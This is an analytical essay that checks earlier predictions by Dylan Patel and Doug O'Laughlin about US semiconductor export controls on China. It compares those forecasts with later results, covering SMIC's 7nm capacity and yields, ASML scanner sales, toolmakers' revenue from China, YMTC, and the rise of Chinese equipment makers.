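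The case supports O'Laughlin's belief that SMIC had American help. He was also right to look at ordinary equipment, because these implanters were not on the list of advanced machines. But the case is poor evidence for Patel's account of shell companies, since Applied shipped to SMIC and its listed subsidiaries by name. The order does not establish that any of the implanters went into 7nm production. SMIC told Applied that a shortage of them was holding up its expansion in Beijing, while Fuller places the 7nm work in Shanghai.

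### The 1980i after October 2023

The 2022 rules were meant to catch scanners that could print features of 45 nanometres or less. Graphien points out that BIS set k at 0.35 in the formula, which gives an immersion scanner a resolution of 50 nanometres on paper and so exempted all of them. The 2023 rule lowered k to 0.25, and the same scanner now comes out at about 36. It also has to fall into one of two overlay bands, which BIS measures by printing both layers on the same machine:

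- 1.50 nanometres or less
- more than 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres.

ASML rates the 1980Di, the usual version of the 1980i, at 1.6 nanometres, so it falls into the second band. The rule covers only machines that meet both conditions, so it does not ban the oldest immersion scanners, which align too poorly. Graphien had feared that the new resolution figure might ban every immersion scanner ever made.

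A few hours after the release, O'Laughlin said in the October 2023 ChinaTalk conversation that on his reading the 1980i "should be on the export list". He was correct, but he did not mention one condition of the rule. The United States normally claims authority over a foreign-made machine only if controlled American parts exceed a certain share of its value, usually 25%. For the second band, the Bureau of Industry and Security cut that share to zero, but only for scanners that would be used to make advanced chips, and only where the exporting country has no equivalent control. ASML could therefore keep selling the 1980i to Chinese fabs that made mature chips. The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the model in September 2024. A year later, Patel and colleagues reported that the scanners were still entering China, and that even some SMIC sites could receive them.

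It therefore mattered where each scanner went later, and O'Laughlin doubted that anyone could police this. He said SMIC could probably use a scanner bought for mature chips to make advanced ones. A small fab would need a new licence to pass its scanner on to SMIC, but he questioned whether Chinese firms would respect an American rule. A member of the public had raised the same objection with BIS, which replied that such transfers already required permission and that toolmakers usually have staff on site, though Patel suspected these engineers of looking away.

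A later case partly supports him. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, signed in December 2025, fined a German engineering firm $1.5 million. Its Shanghai subsidiary had arranged for Chinese suppliers to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure sensors and similar parts to SMIC Beijing in 2021 and 2022 without licences. BIS learned of the deliveries because Exyte reported itself, which a Chinese distributor with no foreign parent would have had little reason to do. Scanners are easier to track than flowmeters because they are enormous and depend on ASML for service, but an outsider would still struggle to see which wafers SMIC runs through one.

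### How much SMIC can make now

In the October 2023 conversation, Patel cited analysts who put SMIC's 7nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity for 7nm and better would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called the estimate conservative. If those figures are right, SMIC more than doubled its advanced capacity in the two years after BIS tightened the rules.

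Reports from 2026 are consistent with growth but do not establish the number. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. Revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. But *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes SMIC's co-chief executive attributing unexpected demand to AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly use mature processes.

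Supply was still short. Patel and colleagues had expected that SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips by the end of 2025. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, considered SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design skill. Both could be true if Huawei is served first and other chip companies have to wait. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may become a second supplier. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) cites a Reuters report from March that Hua Hong had developed 7nm capacity. In April, Washington ordered American toolmakers to stop selling to some of its sites. James still called SMIC the country's only 7nm-class foundry in August, so Hua Hong had probably not reached volume production.

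Estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, have become less favourable. In 2023 Patel rejected claims that it was only 10%. He had heard that SMIC's defect rate was about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's, and benchmarks showed little variation between phones. He admitted this evidence was soft. By 2025, he and his colleagues were calling SMIC's 7nm yields poor.

Chip size explains some of the difference. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is e^(−defect density × area). At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about 87% of phone processors, which are roughly one square centimetre, would have no defects, compared with 43% of AI processors of six square centimetres. The 43% still includes chips that work but run too slowly.

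Patel and his co-authors also predicted in 2023 that Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026. They estimated that making it without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Since lithography is only about 30% of the cost of a 5nm process, the total cost would rise by less than 20%, not counting any loss of yield. Graphien was unsure about 5nm, given how many passes 7nm already took. In December 2025, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 used a new SMIC process, N+3, which was denser than N+2 but well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC had moved beyond 7nm roughly when Patel expected, but had not yet reached what he called a true 5nm.

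## What happened to foreign toolmakers' sales, and can Chinese toolmakers replace them?

In *US Export Restrictions, Intel Layoffs, Applied Materials, and TSMC*, O'Laughlin expected the October 2022 rules to cost American toolmakers 70–90% of their revenue in China. Within two years, the three largest were all selling more there than before. He also wrote in that piece that the flash-memory maker YMTC was "screwed" and that worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment would probably fall to $65–72 billion in 2023. The spending figure was Patel's, and O'Laughlin admitted he had not looked into it closely.

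### The Applied Materials calculation

The same post gives a much better estimate, from Applied Materials. The company had just warned that the rules would cut its sales by $400 million, give or take $150 million, in the quarter ending on 30 October 2022. It expected to lose a similar amount the next quarter, which O'Laughlin found odd.

China had brought in about 27% of Applied's $6.5 billion in sales the previous quarter, or about $1.76 billion ($135 million a week). The rules came out with only three weeks left in the current quarter, so the $400 million Applied expected to lose was nearly all of its Chinese sales for those weeks. It expected to lose about the same amount in the next quarter, which had 13 weeks. That is only 23% of the $1.76 billion it would lose if Chinese sales stayed frozen, or 31% at the top of Applied's range. O'Laughlin estimated that about 30% of Applied's Chinese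 business was blocked and treated that figure as an upper bound.

His two explanations for the small loss were that Washington would probably keep licensing the Chinese factories of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and that Applied could send machines meant for blocked customers to others waiting for them.

A 30% loss is hard to reconcile with a fall of 70–90%. O'Laughlin noticed this and said Applied would probably do better than his forecast, but he left both figures in. The larger one was doubtful even on his own numbers. He recalled toolmakers saying that Chinese-owned companies made up about half of their revenue in China. If all of those companies had stopped buying and the foreign-owned factories had kept their licences, the loss would have been about 50%. To reach 70–90%, the foreign-owned factories would also have had to cut their purchases by 40–80%, but BIS had promised to judge those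 factories case by case.

### What the toolmakers sold

Applied's sales did fall by roughly the smaller amount. Its revenue from China was about $1.1 billion in the quarter ending in January 2023, a third less than six months earlier. Lam Research's Chinese revenue fell by about 44% between the September 2022 and March 2023 quarters, though a slump in memory spending was hurting Lam everywhere. Both companies' sales to China then recovered quickly. Applied sold nearly $3 billion of equipment and services to China in the quarter ending in October 2023, and China's share of its revenue peaked at 45% the next quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Materials, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

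The companies' annual results give these shares of revenue from China:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (years to October) | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research (years to June) | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA (years to June) | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| ASML (calendar years, machines only) | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |

A fall of 70–90% would have left Applied Materials with between $0.7 billion and $2.2 billion a year in sales to China. Its actual sales there were $7.2 billion in fiscal 2023 and $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024.

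In ChinaTalk's October 2023 conversation on the new rules, O'Laughlin said that sales of equipment to China "tanked down a little bit", then went up in a straight line once people realised how many loopholes there were. He had the pattern right, although "a little bit" understates a drop of a third or more. Loopholes are only part of the explanation. A lot of the equipment went to fabs that make mature chips, which the rules mostly left alone, and SMIC's 7nm lines were too small to absorb more than a fraction of it. Other customers were also cutting back, so Chinese fabs could buy machines that nobody else was in a hurry to receive. Patel pointed out in ChinaTalk's September 2023 conversation that TSMC had cut $4 billion from its spending plans that year, and that Applied's unit for mature chips had in effect bailed out the rest of the company.

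The decline in 2025 also had several causes. On Applied's November 2025 earnings call (MarketBeat, 2025), chief executive Gary Dickerson said that repeated rule changes had shrunk the market open to the company in China, and that he expected Chinese equipment spending to fall in 2026. But the sums were modest. Parameter's *Applied Materials AMAT Stock Slides on China Demand Warning* reported that new restrictions had blocked $110 million of shipments in one quarter, until Washington temporarily reversed them, and put the threat to the next fiscal year's revenue at $600 million. The $600 million is about 7% of what Applied was earning in China.

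Applied Materials' sales in China had stopped falling by 2026. Its *Form 8-K* (2026) lists $2.51 billion for the quarter ending in July, almost the same as a year earlier. But China's share of revenue fell from 35% to 28%, because sales to the rest of the world grew by 39%. Demand for AI chips has driven most of this growth. The growth continued into the next quarter, when total revenue rose 53% to $10.41 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

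### World spending and YMTC

The forecast for worldwide spending was wrong for a related reason. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put spending on wafer fab equipment in 2023 at about $96 billion, at least a third more than the $65–72 billion O'Laughlin had adopted. Export controls could not have caused most of the predicted fall. He estimated that China made up 10–15% of the world market, so losing all of it would only have cut spending from his $90–92 billion for 2022 to about $77–83 billion. The rest of the fall had to come from memory makers, which were cutting their budgets sharply.

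Those cuts did happen, but Chinese purchases made up for them. According to SEMI, sales of chip equipment to China, including testing and packaging machines, rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. O'Laughlin acknowledged the error in the September 2023 conversation, saying that Chinese demand was the biggest difference between what he and others had expected for the year and what happened.

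In the months after his post, Apple dropped a plan to use YMTC's chips, BIS put the company on the Entity List that December, and it laid off staff. O'Laughlin thought YMTC would be unable to increase its output at all and that the world might therefore run short of flash memory, but flash makers had far too much of it for most of 2023.

State-backed investors put about $7 billion into YMTC. In late 2023, TechInsights found the company's 232-layer flash chip, well beyond the 128-layer threshold in the 2022 rules, in a consumer drive on sale in China. A newer generation, with about 270 working layers, reached shops in early 2025, and in September 2025 YMTC set up a company to build a third factory complex in Wuhan. The controls did not cripple YMTC, but they probably slowed its growth, since it had to replace American etching machines and the engineers who serviced them.

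### ASML's third quarter of 2023

O'Laughlin was angriest about ASML, whose results came out the day after the October 2023 rules. China had taken 46% of its system sales that quarter, almost twice Taiwan's 24%. He called the company a "giant loophole" and said it was trying its hardest to get around American policy. He guessed that the quarter's DUV shipments might be sixty machines, probably enough for several TSMC fabs.

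ASML (2023) reported selling 112 lithography machines in the third quarter of 2023, 105 new and 7 used. TrendForce's *ASML’s Q3 Orders Plummet 40%, 46% Revenue from China* (2023) breaks that total down into 11 EUV scanners, 32 immersion scanners and 69 older DUV models. SMIC needs immersion scanners to make 7nm-class chips, but China cannot have received 60 of them that quarter because ASML sold only 32 worldwide.

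Sixty is plausible as a count of all DUV machines, though. China's 46% share of €5.3 billion comes to about €2.4 billion. ASML's revenue by machine type works out to an average of about €80 million per immersion scanner and €13 million per older model, so some 25 immersion scanners and 35 older machines would match both totals. For SMIC, Patel and his co-authors used a ratio of 15 immersion scanners to about 30,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, 25 scanners would supply nearly two fabs of that size. "Multiple TSMC fabs" was an exaggeration, because one of TSMC's largest sites, at 100,000 wafers a month, would need about fifty immersion scanners.

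In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that Chinese customers had placed most of these orders in 2022. He said ASML had been unable to keep up with worldwide demand and had delivered well under half of what they ordered over two years, but could now catch up because customers elsewhere were delaying. He also said the machines were for mature and "mid-critical" processes and complied with the export rules.

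This explains the sudden jump from 8% in the first quarter, and a single quarter is a poor guide. Over the whole of 2023, China and Taiwan each took about 30%. But the explanation does not refute O'Laughlin's suspicion that Chinese buyers had anticipated the restrictions, since they could have ordered in 2022 for the same reason. ASML also could not guarantee what a fab would later print with an immersion scanner. Wennink did not expect such volumes to recur in 2024, but they did, with China taking 49% of system sales in each of the first two quarters. The backlog was therefore either very large or still growing.

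### Copied machines

O'Laughlin's opinion of Chinese toolmakers rose quickly. In September 2023 he said they had only ever won very small parts of the advanced process, or work on much older generations that needed less precision. He said SMEE, a Shanghai company and China's best-known maker of lithography machines, had essentially nothing to do with lithography in the usual sense, because its machines mostly printed patterns for chip packaging and circuit boards. That fairly described most of its sales, but SMEE also offered a scanner for 90nm chips.

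A month later O'Laughlin talked about how good the Chinese copies of foreign tools were. Patel recalled seeing a machine at a trade show that looked exactly like Applied's Endura, which deposits thin metal films, and O'Laughlin identified its maker as Naura, China's largest toolmaker. He said China had always advanced this way, with companies copying a good product, making it more cheaply and then trying to improve it. He was sure that some of the machines Applied sold to China went straight to laboratories that took them apart.

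In ChinaTalk's April 2025 conversation about Huawei, he said that Huawei had also stolen designs from the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC, the latter a maker of etching machines. He said that he and Patel had seen tools identical to ones from KLA and from Disco, a Japanese firm whose machines cut and grind wafers. He called SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, functionally an arm of Huawei.

Machines that look identical may perform differently. A machine's value depends on whether it gives the same result on the ten-thousandth wafer as on the first, which nobody can judge at a trade show. Patel gave more useful evidence when he said that Huawei had bought about $8 billion of equipment in the previous year and was running wafers through its own tools and imported ones side by side, adjusting its own until the results matched.

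Lithography machines have been the hardest to copy. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic DUV scanner with an overlay of 8 nanometres, five times worse than the 1.6 nanometres ASML quotes for the 1980Di. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to SiCarrier. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

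ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress and lacked momentum, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He had reason to reassure shareholders. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reported that rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough had sent equipment shares sharply lower in July. Still, ASML was reporting record sales when he spoke, and a Chinese scanner good enough for mass production would have been hard to hide from its biggest potential buyers.

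### Design software

O'Laughlin thought design software, or EDA, was much harder to copy than machines. He argued in October 2023 that an EDA suite consists of thousands of libraries built up over time, and that a good team could reproduce perhaps five of them, but not a thousand at once. He thought a startup with $250 million could never do it, but a state might if it had massive financing and plenty of time and worked through the libraries one by one, especially from pirated copies.

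It is unclear from the transcript what O'Laughlin wanted Washington to do about this. He said it made no sense to treat equipment and EDA differently, and that the EDA restrictions "have never made any sense to me". Perhaps he thought the US should restrict EDA much more tightly, because China would find it the hardest product to replace. Patel had noted a month earlier that the EDA limits applied only to software for 3nm chips. But O'Laughlin also said that China would reach the same outcome in the long term, which sounds more like an argument that restrictions are futile.

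In May 2025 the US imposed a broad cut-off of chip-design software, telling the main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the order about five weeks later as part of a trade truce, too soon to show whether Chinese designers could manage without the software. That October Qiyunfang, an affiliate of SiCarrier, introduced software for designing circuit diagrams and circuit boards, but it doesn't do the much harder job of laying out an advanced chip.

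### Do controls speed up replacement?

Chinese fabs used to have little reason to buy domestic machines. A machine that drifts out of adjustment can ruin wafers worth far more than the savings on its price, so fabs prefer models already proven elsewhere. But a toolmaker cannot improve its machine without running wafers in a working fab. Export controls help break this deadlock, because a fab that cannot count on foreign supplies will put up with a worse machine while local engineers fix it. Critics of the controls argue that Washington is therefore creating the competitors it fears.

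Sales figures up to 2024 give this argument only limited support. Naura's revenue doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan, and AMEC's nearly doubled, to 9 billion, but the Chinese market grew almost as fast. The two companies' combined revenue equalled about 10% of SEMI's total for equipment sales in China in 2022 and 11% in 2024. This measure is rough, because it includes Naura's other products and leaves out many smaller toolmakers, but it suggests that the two companies mostly grew with the market. Fuller also concluded in late 2023 that China had made little progress in replacing critical foreign equipment.

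Replacement seems to have sped up since. By one widely repeated estimate, domestic machines made up 35% of the equipment in Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines where no domestic machine was available. China still has to import some equipment for those lines. Dickerson said Applied was holding its share wherever it could still sell. If so, export rules and weaker spending, rather than competition from Naura, explained most of the Chinese revenue it lost in 2025.

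Selling freely probably would not have prevented any of this either. Beijing had been trying to replace imported chip equipment for decades before 2022, as Schneider noted, and according to O'Laughlin, every machine sold to China also served as a template for a copy. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers more willing customers but made the best foreign designs harder to obtain.

One response is to restrict the parts inside the machines. Toolmakers buy vacuum valves, pumps, power supplies, gas controllers and optics from specialists, many of them American, Japanese or European. Without these parts, Naura and SiCarrier would find it much harder to meet the demand created by controls on finished machines. The testimony in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* argues that large gaps in the equipment controls have meaningfully enabled China's rapid progress. Patel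 made a similar complaint about subsystems and metrology equipment in April 2025. He called metrology "completely a US industry", which is an overstatement, since Japanese firms such as Lasertec and Hitachi High-Tech also sell inspection machines.

Critics can object again that Chinese parts makers would gain captive customers too. Patel gave the best answer in September 2023, when he compared the supply chain to a 200-piece jigsaw. He said China can remake a few missing pieces at an affordable cost, but not a hundred at once. So far the United States has mostly removed a few at a time. In December 2024 it put Naura and SiCarrier on the Entity List, which stopped them from buying American parts without a license. But they could still look for replacements in Japan and Europe, and they have had two years to do so.
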